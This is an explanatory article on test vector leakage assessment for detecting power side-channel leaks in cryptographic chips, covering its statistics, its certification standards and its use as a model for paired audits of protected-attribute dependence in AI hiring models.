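# Test vector leakage assessment as a model for testing whether an AI model's outputs depend on protected attributes

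## What does leakage assessment ask of a chip, and what is the matching question for an AI model?

Test vector leakage assessment (TVLA) is a statistical test from cryptographic engineering. Laboratories use it to check whether a chip that handles secret keys, such as the one in a bank card, leaks information about its data through a physical quantity like its power use. In the best-known version, an engineer records the chip's power use while it repeatedly encrypts one fixed input, does the same with random inputs, and compares the two sets of recordings. The chip fails if the t-statistic, a measure of the evidence for a difference, is above 4.5 or below -4.5.

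People who audit artificial intelligence (AI) models have a similar problem. They want to know whether a model that screens job applications or gives medical advice produces different output when only a protected attribute changes. A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as race or sex, and law or policy restricts decisions based on it. Like chip testers, auditors control the inputs to a system and have to decide whether a difference in what comes out is real or noise.

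### How a chip's power use gives away its data

Chips compute by switching transistors, which takes power. The number of transistors that switch depends partly on the numbers in the calculation. For example, more transistors may switch when a chip adds the hexadecimal bytes A7 and B9 than when it adds 01 and 00 (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011, *Introduction to differential power analysis*). Anyone who can put a small resistor in the chip's supply line and attach an oscilloscope can record a trace, which is a series of power measurements taken across one operation. Engineers call this kind of unintended output a side channel. It can leak information even when the cipher is mathematically sound and the chip returns the right answer.

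A single trace usually reveals little. Kocher and colleagues captured 4,000 traces from a smart card while it encrypted random inputs with the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a common cipher. They sorted the traces by the value of one bit that the card was computing at a particular moment, then compared the measurements from that moment. The measurements averaged 116.9 units (standard deviation 10.7) when the bit was 1 and 121.9 units (standard deviation 9.7) when it was 0. The two ranges overlap too much for one measurement to reliably reveal the bit. Averaging many traces makes the difference detectable because it reduces the random noise but preserves the effect of the bit.

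The attacker can then find the key one byte at a time. The bit depends on one byte of the input, which the attacker knows, and one byte of the key, which has only 256 possible values. For each possible value, the attacker works out what the bit would have been in every trace, sorts the traces into two groups accordingly and subtracts one group's average from the other's. A wrong guess sorts the traces more or less at random, so the difference stays close to zero. The right guess produces a clear spike. Repeating this for all sixteen key bytes, on the same set of traces, yields the whole 128-bit key. *Differential Power Analysis*, the 1999 paper by Kocher, Jaffe and Jun that introduced the method, reports that they had used power analysis to extract keys from almost 50 products.

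### Why evaluators wanted a more general test

The obvious way to check a chip's security is to attack it. In the simplest form, which Kocher (2005) described in *Design and Validation Strategies for Obtaining Assurance in Countermeasures to Power Analysis*, the chip passes if a laboratory cannot extract its keys. This test is fairly cheap, gives a clear verdict, and does not require the manufacturer to reveal its design. But the results depended on the laboratory. Inexperienced laboratories missed flaws that better ones would have found, and some vendors chose weak laboratories for their lower prices and higher pass rates. A successful attack also proves that a chip is insecure, but even a skilled laboratory's failure is only some evidence that it is secure.

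The list of attacks also keeps growing. Schneider and Moradi (2015), in *Leakage Assessment Methodology*, point out that an evaluator has to choose a type of attack, an intermediate value to target and a model of how the chip leaks. Each combination is a separate attack to run, and running them all still does not cover everything an adversary might try. Whitnall and Oswald, in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, a study of the international standard that adopted TVLA, call running attacks one by one unsustainable for this reason.

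Common Criteria, a certification scheme for high-security chips, still relies on attack-based testing. In 2024 the security company NinjaLab described a side-channel flaw in the cryptographic library of Infineon, a large chip maker. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the scheme's highest level. Exploiting it takes physical access to the device, expensive equipment and technical skill. The episode shows that a long series of expert evaluations can miss a flaw, though it doesn't prove that TVLA would have caught this one.

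In *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation* (2011), Goodwill, Jun and colleagues proposed that laboratories test directly whether a chip's power use depends on sensitive data anywhere in the calculation. Attacks that use power measurements work only if this dependence exists. A chip can therefore fail the test even if nobody has recovered a key, and the operator does not have to keep up with research on attacks. This makes the test more general, but Schneider and Moradi note that its result does not show how hard an actual attack would be.

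### The matching question for an AI model

For an AI model, a protected attribute takes the place of the chip's secret data, and the model's output takes the place of the trace. The matching question is whether the decision, score or text changes when only the protected attribute changes. If it does not, the model has the property computer scientists call noninterference. As with the chip, the tester does not need a theory of how the dependence arises or whom it might harm.

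In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) examined this question in fourteen language models using a paired audit, a test that submits two versions of a case differing only in the signal of a protected attribute. They built pairs of candidate profiles for about 6,000 real job postings. The profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The models had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone screen.

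GPT-3.5-turbo, the only 2023 model in the set, gave both candidates the same answer in the great majority of the 24,024 pairs. Only the White-named candidate got a "yes" in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named one did in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Among the models released in 2024 or later, none significantly favoured White names, and most favoured Black names by a small margin.

Audits can also test outputs other than yes-or-no decisions. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models judged how qualified a candidate was from identical résumés under different names. Not all audits find an effect. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management* (2026) cites a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran across hiring, lending and medical triage, in which the applications differed only by name. None of the replication's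 36 planned comparisons remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

The match with the chip is loose because an engineer sets the chip's input directly, while an auditor can at best signal race or sex, usually through a name. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, points out this limit on auditors.

### Telling a difference from noise

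Two groups of measurements almost never have exactly the same average, even when nothing distinguishes them. Statisticians therefore start from a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no real difference. For the chip, the null hypothesis is that average power use at a given moment is the same in both groups. For the hiring model, it is that the name does not affect the rate of "yes" answers.

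The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. If the p-value is very small, chance alone would seldom produce such a difference, so the tester rejects the null hypothesis. The test does not give the probability that the null hypothesis is true, although people often misread the p-value that way.

A test can report a difference that doesn't exist, which is a false positive, or miss one that does. The tester controls the risk of a false positive by choosing the threshold. Statistical power, which is unrelated to the electrical power in the traces, is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size. A stricter threshold reduces false positives but also lowers statistical power, so the tester needs more measurements to avoid missing more differences. Whitnall and Oswald stress that statistical power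 matters most when a test finds no difference, because that result means little if the test was unlikely to detect one.

The "stated size" needs a unit. Raw units such as volts or points on a score can't be compared across devices or models, so statisticians often use a standardised effect size, which is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation of the measurements. On the smart card, the averages differed by 5 units and the standard deviation was about 10, so the standardised effect size was about 0.5. By the psychologist Jacob Cohen's widely used convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Whitnall and Oswald argue that much smaller effects deserve attention in chip testing than in medicine or psychology, because traces are easy to collect and the security stakes are high.

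TVLA rests on a version of the t-statistic due to the statistician B. L. Welch, which allows the two groups to differ in size and in spread:

t = (mean A − mean B) / √(sA²/nA + sB²/nB)

Here sA and sB are the standard deviations of the two groups, and nA and nB are the numbers of measurements in them. The numerator is the observed difference, and the denominator is its estimated standard error, which is roughly how much the difference would vary by chance between repetitions of the experiment. A t of 5 means the observed difference is five times its standard error.

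Suppose group A averages 10.2 and group B averages 10.0, both with a standard deviation of 2. With 5,000 measurements in each group, each term under the root in the formula is 4/5,000, or 0.0008. Their sum is 0.0016, its root is 0.04, and t is 0.2/0.04 = 5.0. This exceeds TVLA's threshold of 4.5, so it counts as a leak.

With 1,000 measurements in each group and the same averages and standard deviations, the standard error rises to about 0.089 and t falls to about 2.2. The p-value is about 0.025, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in forty experiments. This t is below TVLA's threshold, so the test does not detect a leak.

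The difference is 0.2 and the standardised effect size is 0.1 in both cases, yet the verdict changes. This is because the t-statistic measures the strength of the evidence for a difference, which depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. For a given difference and spread, t grows with the square root of the number of measurements, so a tester who takes enough measurements can make any real difference exceed any threshold. Whitnall and Oswald conclude that someone has to decide, on grounds from outside the test, which differences are of practical concern. For a chip, those grounds concern what an attacker could do with the leak, while for a hiring model they are legal and moral, and people disagree about them.

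### Two things that "bias" can mean

People who call a model biased may mean that the protected attribute causes a change in its output, so the same application gets a different answer under a different name. Or they may mean that outcomes differ between groups when the model is in real use. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) makes the same distinction between causal notions of fairness and associative ones, which concern correlations between an attribute and an outcome.

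The best-known case of the second kind is COMPAS, a tool that many US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, COMPAS does not base its predictions on race. But the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of White defendants. An auditor who changed a defendant's race but none of the questionnaire answers would get the same score each time, so the test would not reveal this disparity.

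*Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) notes that a model can also treat individuals differently because of a protected attribute even when its overall rates are the same for each group. A hiring model could, for instance, mark women down for engineering posts and men down for nursing posts by amounts that cancel out, so that the overall rates for men and women match.

TVLA is an experiment in which the tester chooses the inputs and so can attribute a difference in the traces to the data. Its natural counterpart is the paired audit, which measures what *Testing discrimination in practice* calls a treatment effect, rather than the correlation found by comparing real-world outcomes. The comparison between leakage assessment and bias testing is therefore mainly about the first meaning, causal dependence.

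That leaves out much of what people complain about. A later chapter of the same textbook, which covers discrimination more broadly, discusses the pay gap between male and female Uber drivers. Men were less likely to leave the platform and drove more hours each week, so they built up more experience. An audit that swapped drivers' names could test how riders respond to a woman's name, but it could not have shown that experience contributed to the pay gap.

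Lawsuits also tend to start from outcomes. In June 2026, a judge let plaintiffs pursue claims that Workday's software had unlawfully weeded out job applicants at other companies (*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, Claims Journal, 2026). The ruling does not settle whether the software discriminated. A paired audit could help answer that, but it would not show how many real applicants lost a chance at a job.

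## How is a TVLA evaluation carried out?

In 2011, Goodwill and colleagues proposed a procedure that specifies which key and inputs to use, how to record, sort and compare the traces, and which results mean that a device fails. They presented it at a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) workshop on testing against non-invasive attacks, which observe a device without opening it. The method is named after test vectors, the engineering term for prescribed inputs.

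The proposal's worked example is AES at a moderate security level. With a 128-bit key, AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time in ten rounds. In a typical round, the chip replaces each byte using a fixed lookup table called the S-box, mixes the bytes, and XORs the result with a round key derived from the main key. XOR gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. An attacker wants to learn about the values between the rounds, because they depend on the key and the chip never outputs them.

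### What the laboratory knows and controls

First, the vendor lists the algorithms on the chip and explains their design. It also identifies which uses of them are open to side-channel attack, describes the chip's countermeasures and explains why these should be enough. The vendor must also document that the countermeasures switch on when they should. The laboratory checks these claims before it measures anything.

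The vendor then supplies a test device that accepts the prescribed keys and inputs but is otherwise identical to the final product. If the algorithm uses a random number, the laboratory must be able to set it or find out what it was. Because the laboratory knows the key and the input, it can calculate the internal values that an attacker would have to guess.

The amount of data the laboratory collects depends on how much an attacker could get. For AES at this level, Goodwill and colleagues set a minimum of 5,000 operations and three hours of collection. If a chip limits how many times an attacker can observe encryption under the same key, the laboratory applies that limit to its test.

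Some of the work still depends on the tester's judgement. The proposal sets minimum requirements for the oscilloscope, such as a bandwidth of at least 50% of the chip's clock rate for software and 80% for hardware, but the tester chooses which power line to measure and may sample faster than the minimum. In a later set of slides, *Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA) for Side Channel Analysis*, Goodwill (2015) says that laboratories have to develop skill in finding the signal. He recommends checking the set-up on values that are not sensitive, such as the cipher's input or output. If the laboratory can't see even those in the traces, a clean result elsewhere is little evidence that the chip doesn't leak.

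### Collecting the traces

The laboratory uses one published key throughout. For AES-128 it is 0123456789abcdef123456789abcdef0 in hexadecimal. With this key it records two sets of traces:

- **Varying inputs:** 2n encryptions. The first input is all zeros, and the output of each encryption becomes the input of the next.
- **Fixed input:** n encryptions of a single prescribed input.

The tester chooses n after reading the vendor's documents. The 2n varying encryptions should be twice the number an attacker could reasonably collect, because the laboratory later splits them in two and runs each test twice. Feeding outputs back in as inputs gives a sequence that looks statistically random, because a good cipher's output does, but that any other laboratory can reproduce exactly.

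Power measurements drift slightly over time, for example when the chip or the measuring equipment warms up. If a laboratory recorded all the fixed-input traces in the morning and all the varying ones in the afternoon, the drift alone could produce a difference between the averages. Goodwill and colleagues therefore recommend interleaving, or mixing the n fixed-input encryptions in with the first n varying ones, so that any drift affects both groups about equally. The tool dudect, which looks for leaks in how long a calculation takes, similarly randomises the order of its inputs, according to *The Price of Peeking* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026).

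The laboratory records the key, input and output of every encryption and checks that the output is correct. A chip can malfunction during hours of continuous measurement, and a trace of a failed encryption would contaminate the data.

Next, the laboratory aligns the traces, because the test compares the same moment of the calculation across thousands of them. Ideally the chip gives a signal when the encryption starts. Otherwise the laboratory shifts the traces until their shapes match as closely as possible. Poor alignment blurs the averages and makes a leak harder to see, so the laboratory may collect more traces if the vendor can't provide well-aligned measurements.

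The laboratory then calculates Welch's t-statistic at each time point. A trace can contain several thousand points, so one comparison can yield several thousand values of t. Plotted against time, these values form a curve that stays close to zero where the two groups look alike and rises or falls sharply where they differ.

### Why the fixed input is not arbitrary

The fixed input for AES-128 is da39a3ee5e6b4b0d3255bfef95601890. It looks like a random number, but Goodwill and colleagues searched for it. They started from a value produced by a hash function, which turns any text into a random-looking number, and kept adding 1 until the encryption met four conditions. In the middle rounds, at least one byte had to be zero in each of these:

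- the data
- the data after XOR with the round key
- the output of the S-box
- the XOR of a round's input with its output.

The inputs for the two longer key sizes came out of the same search and differ from this one only in the last byte.

The proposal does not explain why the bytes should be zero, but a plausible reason is that zeros make a leak easier to detect. Suppose that a chip uses more power when the byte it is processing contains more 1s. Over random inputs, a byte has four 1s on average. A zero byte has none, so the average power use of the fixed and varying groups will differ as much as possible at that moment. If the fixed input produced a byte with four 1s instead, the two averages would be about the same and the test could miss the leak.

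The condition on a round's input and output would help with chips whose power use depends on how many bits change, because if a byte's input and output XOR to zero, none of its bits has changed.

A different fixed input could therefore give a different result. *Rosita++* (2021), a paper on automatically removing leaks from cryptographic code, explains that passing means only that the test found no leak with those fixed inputs and that number of traces, and that another input or more traces might reveal one.

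### Fixed-versus-random and specific tests

The fixed-versus-random test compares the fixed-input traces with the first n varying-input traces. It can detect a difference in average power regardless of which internal value causes it.

Only the middle third of the encryption counts towards the result, probably because the chip handles the input at the beginning and the output at the end. The inputs and outputs are bound to differ between the two groups, and an attacker may well know them anyway.

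The specific tests use only the varying traces. The tester picks one round, between the second and the eighth for AES-128, and does not tell the vendor which. The laboratory then sorts the traces into groups by the value of one bit or byte in that round and compares the groups' averages, much as Kocher and colleagues did with their smart card.

The full set has 896 specific tests. The first 384 cover single bits: 128 in the XOR of the round's input and output, 128 in the S-box outputs, and 128 in the round's output.

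The remaining 512 tests use the first two bytes of the round's output. Each byte has 256 possible values, and for each value the laboratory compares the traces with that value to all the others. The two groups are very uneven in size, since only about 20 of 5,000 traces would have any given value. Goodwill and colleagues require the byte tests only when n is above 5,000, so smaller evaluations include only the 384 tests on individual bits.

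Goodwill's slides describe the fixed-versus-random test as combining many leaks, so it can fail a device before an attack would be practical. A specific test checks a value that an attacker could exploit directly, and it needs about as many traces as an attack would. It also shows the designer which value is leaking, but it can only find leaks that involve a value on the list.

Both types of test compare averages, so they could miss a leak that affects only the spread of the measurements unless the laboratory transforms the traces first.

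### The pass/fail rule

The laboratory runs every test twice, on two independent sets of traces. For the fixed-versus-random test, it first uses the first half of the fixed-input traces and the matching varying-input traces, then the second half of each. For the specific tests, it uses the first n varying-input traces, then the last n.

A device fails a test if, at any time point, t is above 4.5 in both sets or below -4.5 in both sets. A device that fails any test fails the whole evaluation.

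Suppose t reaches 5.2 at the 1,000th time point in the first set. The device fails if t also reaches 4.8 at that point in the second set. It passes if t is -4.8 there instead, because the differences go in opposite directions. It also passes if t reaches 4.8 in the second set only at the 1,200th point.

The rule is needed because a long trace has so many time points that t may cross 4.5 at one of them by chance, even though the threshold is strict. A chance crossing is unlikely to recur at the same point and in the same direction in the second set. A real leak should appear in both sets. The remaining risk of a false positive depends on how many points and tests the evaluation includes.

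The 4.5 threshold applies when n is above 100. With fewer than 100 traces, the t-statistic that corresponds to a given level of confidence depends more heavily on the sample sizes and standard deviations, so it can vary between time points. The laboratory must then calculate the threshold for each point, and the device fails if any point reaches 99.5% confidence in both sets.

### Results on three devices

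Goodwill and colleagues tried the procedure on a smart card running AES in software and on two AES designs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. The smart card and one FPGA design had no protection against power analysis. The other FPGA design used masking, which combines internal values with random numbers so that the chip's power use reveals less about them.

| Device | Highest fixed-versus-random t | Specific tests | Data collection | Result |
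|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected smart card | 74.9 | Passed only the XOR bits (highest t 4.17) | 4 minutes | Fail |
| Unprotected FPGA | 190 | Passed only the S-box bits (4.23) and round-output bits (3.68) | 50 minutes | Fail |
| Masked FPGA | Not run | Passed all (3.94) | 3 hours | Pass |

Both unprotected devices failed the fixed-versus-random test by a wide margin, but they leaked through different intermediate values. The smart card failed on the S-box and round-output bits and passed on the XOR of the round's input and output. The FPGA did the reverse, possibly because it overwrites the old data with the new in each round, so its power use depends mainly on which bits change. A laboratory that tested only the XOR bits, or only the S-box bits, would have passed one of the two leaking devices.

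The laboratory ran the tests while still collecting traces and stopped once a device had clearly failed, so neither failing device needed the full three hours. The smart card took four minutes of collection, which at 12 traces a second is fewer than 3,000 traces, compared with about 130,000 in the full session. Including analysis, the evaluation took 14 minutes for the smart card and 62 minutes for the unprotected FPGA. A device can pass only after the full session, because a leak might still appear in the traces not yet collected.

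Stopping early makes false alarms more likely, because every extra look at the data is another chance to cross the threshold by luck. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured this on recordings of a chip's electromagnetic emissions, which they labelled at random so that there was no difference to find. Checking the 4.5 threshold repeatedly raised a false alarm in 2.7 to 12.9% of runs, depending on the recording, compared with 0 to 4.7% for a single check at the end. This hardly matters when t is 74.9 or 190, but it would for a device whose t only just crossed the threshold.

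The masked FPGA's pass covers only the specific tests. Its usage mode did not allow repeated encryptions of the same data under the same key, so the laboratory could not collect fixed-input traces. The laboratory ran the specific tests on round 7 and then on all the other middle rounds, and found no leak.

In *Is your design leaking keys?*, Jun and Rohatgi describe a masked AES design on an FPGA that passed every specific test but clearly failed the fixed-versus-random test. Its masking was only partly effective. They collected 3 million encryptions overnight, far more than the 216,000 planned for the masked device in 2011, so the results for the two devices are not directly comparable. Still, the case shows that passing the specific tests can't replace running the fixed-versus-random test.

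### From proposal to international standard

TVLA became part of an international standard, ISO/IEC 17825, in 2016. The standard covers tests for non-invasive attacks on cryptographic products. It applies to products seeking the two highest of the four security levels in a broader standard, ISO/IEC 19790.

Symmetric ciphers such as AES use the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Whitnall and Oswald report that for these ciphers, the 2016 edition made TVLA the only required test against attacks that combine many traces. In other cases, the edition still required laboratories to try standard attacks, according to *A Systematic Appraisal of Side Channel Evaluation Strategies* by Azouaoui, Bellizia and colleagues.

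The 2016 edition called for 10,000 traces at level 3 and 100,000 at level 4. Collection could take up to 6 hours per test at level 3 and 24 hours at level 4. Whitnall and Oswald found the trace counts ambiguous because they could apply to the fixed and random groups separately or together, or to each repetition of the test.

The standard departed from the original proposal in other ways. *Rosita* (2019), an earlier paper on removing leaks from code, notes that the standard called for two fixed inputs, which the analyst had to find and which had to have the same special properties as the published ones. The standard also allowed a much higher false positive rate for each test than a threshold of 4.5 implies.

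The second edition, ISO/IEC (2024), has since replaced that edition. It still covers levels 3 and 4 and requires vendors to supply information about their products. One annex sets mandatory pass/fail criteria. In the final draft, ISO/IEC (2023), that annex has separate entries for each level's time limit, data processing and pass/fail condition. Laboratories do not have to test for the more complex attacks that combine several points of a trace. Because the revision updated the test methods, the trace counts and error rates of the 2016 edition may no longer apply.

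The security company Secure-IC quotes its co-founder Sylvain Guilley, lead editor of the revised standard, as saying that compliant products will have "significantly higher resistance" to attack. The standard's introduction is more cautious. It rates the assurance the method can give as low to medium, because the tester treats the chip as a closed box, and warns that attackers with more resources may still succeed against a product that passed.

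The US standard for cryptographic products, FIPS 140-3, is linked less directly to TVLA. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards*, it relies on the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 19790, but another NIST document, SP 800-140F, replaces the part on tests for non-invasive attacks. NIST published SP 800-140F in March 2020. A draft revision, Schaffer's *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics* (2021), was unfinished in January 2025, and NIST still listed it as a draft in January 2026. A new edition of ISO/IEC 17825 therefore does not automatically change what US laboratories must test.

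Engineers also use TVLA outside certification, sometimes before a chip exists. *SPARC* (2026) describes a system that simulates a processor design running with two different keys and compares the results at each clock cycle. The system applies the usual 4.5 threshold to each cycle and looks for the signals and instructions responsible for any leak.

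## What does the 4.5 threshold guarantee?

The 4.5 threshold limits how often TVLA reports a leak that isn't there. If a chip's average power use at some moment is the same for both groups of traces, t will be above 4.5 or below -4.5 about 7 times in a million. The threshold does not limit how often the test misses a real leak, because that also depends on the size of the leak and the number of traces. The test can miss most small leaks.

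### The false positive rate at one point

If a chip leaks nothing at a given time point and an engineer repeats the experiment many times with large groups, the values of t will be very close to a standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. This holds even if the individual measurements don't follow a bell curve, because averages of many measurements tend to follow one.

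The false positive rate is the share of the curve that lies beyond the threshold. About 3.4 millionths of the curve lies above 4.5 and the same amount lies below -4.5, so the two-sided rate is about 6.8 × 10⁻⁶, or one in 147,000. *Beyond TVLA* (Mikulec, Breier and Hou, 2026) gives the same figure. A false positive rate of 5%, which is common in the social sciences, corresponds to a threshold of 1.96.

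Engineers usually round the false positive rate to 0.00001 and express it as 99.999% confidence. Goodwill and colleagues gave that figure for evaluations with n above 5,000, and 99.99% for smaller ones. They mentioned confidence levels from 95% to 99.99999% as possible choices, but did not explain why they chose 4.5.

In the byte tests, one group can have as few as 20 traces. The normal curve is a poor approximation for groups that small because extreme values of t are more common. For these tests, Goodwill and colleagues promised a confidence of at least 99.95%, which allows a false positive rate of up to 0.0005, more than 70 times the usual rate.

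The 99.999% confidence level is the chance that t stays within the threshold at a point that does not leak. People sometimes misread it as the chance that the chip is secure, much as they misread p-values. For example, *POLARIS* (2025), a paper on using explainable AI to protect chip designs, describes an implementation as protected "with 99.999% confidence" if t stays within the threshold. Calculating the chance that a chip is secure would require knowing how often the test misses leaks and how common leaky chips are.

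### Long traces and the second data set

The chance of at least one false positive grows with the length of the trace. Suppose a chip doesn't leak and its trace has 100,000 independent points. The expected number of false positives is 100,000 × 6.8 × 10⁻⁶, or about 0.68. The probability of at least one, known as the family-wise error rate, is 1 − (1 − 6.8 × 10⁻⁶)^100,000, or about 49%. A laboratory that used only one set of traces would therefore fail this chip about half the time.

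Bias audits that make many comparisons have the same problem. With 36 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 84%.

TVLA deals with this by requiring a matching result in a second set of traces. Call the false positive rate for one test α. The first set can cross in either direction, which has probability α. The second set has to match that direction, which has probability α/2. The chance of both at a given point is α²/2, so over m independent points the chance of at least one matching pair is:

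1 − (1 − α²/2)^m

Whitnall and Oswald use this formula in their study of ISO/IEC 17825. With a threshold of 4.5, α²/2 is about 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹. Over 100,000 points, the chance of failing a sound chip is about 2 × 10⁻⁶, compared with about one in two without the second data set. Whitnall and Oswald calculate that matching false positives would become a real concern only with traces of around 10 billion points.

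An evaluation also includes many separate tests, which has the same effect as making the trace longer. On traces of 100,000 points, the fixed-versus-random test and the 384 single-bit tests would together make 38.5 million comparisons. The chance of failing a sound chip would still be only about 0.09%.

The byte tests could be a bigger problem. If their false positive rate were as high as 0.0005, the 512 tests would produce 6.4 matching false positives on average on traces of that length. This is an upper limit for an evaluation with barely 5,000 traces in each data set. In the three-hour session planned for the smart card in 2011, each byte value would have appeared in about 170 traces, so the rate would have been much closer to the normal one.

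The points in a real trace are not independent, because an oscilloscope takes several measurements per clock cycle and neighbouring measurements tend to rise and fall together. False positives therefore come in clusters. Their expected number is the same as it would be for independent points, but fewer experiments have any.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis's experiment with randomly labelled real recordings shows roughly how much dependence between points matters. On recordings with 13,000 points, a single check at the end gave a false positive in 3.1 to 4.7% of runs, whereas independent points would give about 8%. On recordings with 20,000 points, the rate was 0 to 2.0%, compared with about 13% for independent points. All the recordings came from one device, so the gap could be larger or smaller on other devices.

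### Should the threshold depend on the length of the trace?

Instead of repeating the test, a laboratory could raise the threshold for longer traces. Ding, Zhang and colleagues, in *Towards Sound and Optimal Leakage Detection Procedure*, argue for this. They consider a version of TVLA in which a device fails as soon as t crosses 4.5 at any point, without a second data set. A fixed threshold then treats devices unequally, because a sound device with long traces is much more likely to fail than a sound device with short ones. Other researchers had suggested a threshold of 5 for long traces, but Ding and colleagues show that this also breaks down as traces get longer:

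| Points in trace | Chance of failing a sound device at 4.5 | Chance at 5 | Threshold that keeps the chance at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07% | 0.006% | 4.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.06% | 4.89 |
| 10,000 | 6.6% | 0.6% | 5.33 |
| 100,000 | 50% | 5.6% | 5.73 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 44% | 6.11 |

To get the thresholds in the last column, they choose an acceptable family-wise error rate. They then calculate the false positive rate allowed at each of the m points, 1 − (1 − family-wise rate)^(1/m), and look up the matching value of t. For a family-wise rate of 0.1% and 100,000 points, the rate allowed at each point is about 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to a t of 5.73.

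The threshold rises slowly with the number of points because the tails of the bell curve thin out so quickly. Going from 100 points to a million raises it by only 1.7. But for an 80% chance of detecting a leak at a given point, a laboratory needs about 50% more traces with a threshold of 5.73 than with 4.5.

The Bonferroni correction is simpler and gives almost the same result. It divides the acceptable family-wise rate by the number of tests. In the example above, 0.1% divided by 100,000 is exactly 10⁻⁸. Unlike Ding and colleagues' formula, it does not assume that the points are independent. If they are correlated, the correction still keeps the family-wise rate below the chosen level, but it is stricter than necessary and so misses more leaks.

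In *Multi-Tuple Leakage Detection and the Dependent Signal Issue*, Bronchain, Schneider and Standaert found through simulations and real measurements that the independence assumption often fails. They also found that this can change how well a test detects leaks. Two evaluations with the same threshold and trace length are therefore not necessarily comparable.

Ding and colleagues also object that TVLA uses only the largest t. They propose higher criticism, a statistical method that sorts the p-values from all the points and checks whether there are more small ones than a sound device would produce. Many weak leaks can together produce a clear excess of small p-values even if none crosses the threshold. When a trace has only a few leaks, the method does about as well as using the largest t.

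### The false positive problem in the 2016 standard

The second data set protects a sound device only if the threshold for each test is already strict. Whitnall and Oswald showed this in their 2019 analysis of ISO/IEC (2016), the edition of the standard in force until January 2024. By their reading, that edition kept TVLA's two data sets but set α at 0.05 for each test, about 7,000 times the false-positive rate that a threshold of 4.5 implies.

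With α at 0.05, α²/2 is 0.00125, so one point in 800 would produce a matching pair of false positives by chance. The chance of at least one such pair is more than half for a trace with 600 points and 99.8% for a trace with 5,000. Whitnall and Oswald conclude that a laboratory following the standard exactly would fail practically every device, whether or not it leaked.

In *WiP*, a paper on applying the standard to newer forms of cryptography, Saarinen instead reports that the 2016 edition fixed the threshold at 4.5. If so, the second data set would have kept false positives rare, but the test would have missed many more small leaks than Whitnall and Oswald's figures for α = 0.05 suggest. Saarinen still calls the resulting experiment statistically flawed, partly because it did not account for the family-wise error rate.

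### How small a leak can the test detect?

The earlier worked example had a standardised effect size of 0.1 and 5,000 traces in each group, which gave a t of 5. If a chip had a leak of that size, t would vary around 5 across repeated experiments, with a standard deviation of about 1. It would exceed 4.5 in about 69% of experiments, and the test would miss the leak in the rest. With 1,000 traces in each group, t would vary around 2.2, and the test would detect the leak only about 1% of the time.

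Whitnall and Oswald use a standard formula to work out how many traces a test needs:

N = 4 (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

N is the total number of traces, split equally between the two groups, and d is the standardised effect size. z₁ is the threshold, and z₂ is the margin by which the typical t must exceed it to give the desired statistical power. z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power and 4.26 for 99.999%. Because the formula divides by the square of d, a leak half as large takes four times as many traces to detect.

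Whitnall and Oswald first ask what the test can detect if false negatives are as rare as false positives. They associate TVLA with a false positive rate of 0.00001, so the test could miss a leak only once in 100,000 tests. The smallest effect it can detect this reliably is 0.174 with 10,000 traces and 0.055 with 100,000, the numbers of traces that the 2016 standard specified for security levels 3 and 4. Few laboratories would need to be that certain of finding a leak, and with a power of 80% the limits fall to 0.105 and 0.033.

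To find out whether these limits matter, Whitnall and Oswald measured leaks on three real devices: an ARM processor, an 8051 microcontroller and a custom RFID chip. To decide which leaks were real, they attacked each of the 128 bits that come out of the S-boxes in the first round of AES. They kept the time points where the attack found the right part of the key, both with all the traces and with 99% of them. They didn't use the t-test for this step because it would have found only the leaks it could detect.

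| Device | Traces | Smallest exploitable effect | Median | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARM processor | 10,000 | 0.044 | 0.116 | 0.909 |
| 8051 microcontroller | 10,000 | 0.041 | 0.167 | 1.427 |
| RFID chip | 5,000 | 0.062 | 0.093 | 0.394 |

The smallest exploitable effects were around 0.04. With 10,000 traces and no second data set, a test at TVLA's false positive rate has a 0.8% chance of detecting a leak of that size at a given point. Yet the attacks on the first two devices succeeded at points with leaks that small, also using 10,000 traces.

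TVLA would almost certainly have failed these devices anyway, because each also had much larger leaks. But it could pass a chip whose countermeasures remove the large leaks and leave small ones that an attacker can still use.

Whitnall and Oswald suggest treating even smaller effects, of 0.001, as relevant in practice, because researchers have successfully attacked masked hardware using up to 500 million traces. Detecting an effect of that size at a single point takes about 52 million traces if the false positive and false negative rates are both 5%, and about 300 million if both equal TVLA's false positive rate. Both figures are far above the 100,000 traces in the 2016 standard.

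A device usually leaks at more than one point, which makes it more likely to fail the test, because one detection is enough. Whitnall and Oswald modelled a trace of 1,400 points with 30 leaks of size 0.04. With 10,000 traces, the chance of finding at least one leak was 21%, compared with 0.8% for any particular leak. With 100,000 traces, the test was almost certain to find at least one.

### Repeating the test or correcting for the number of tests

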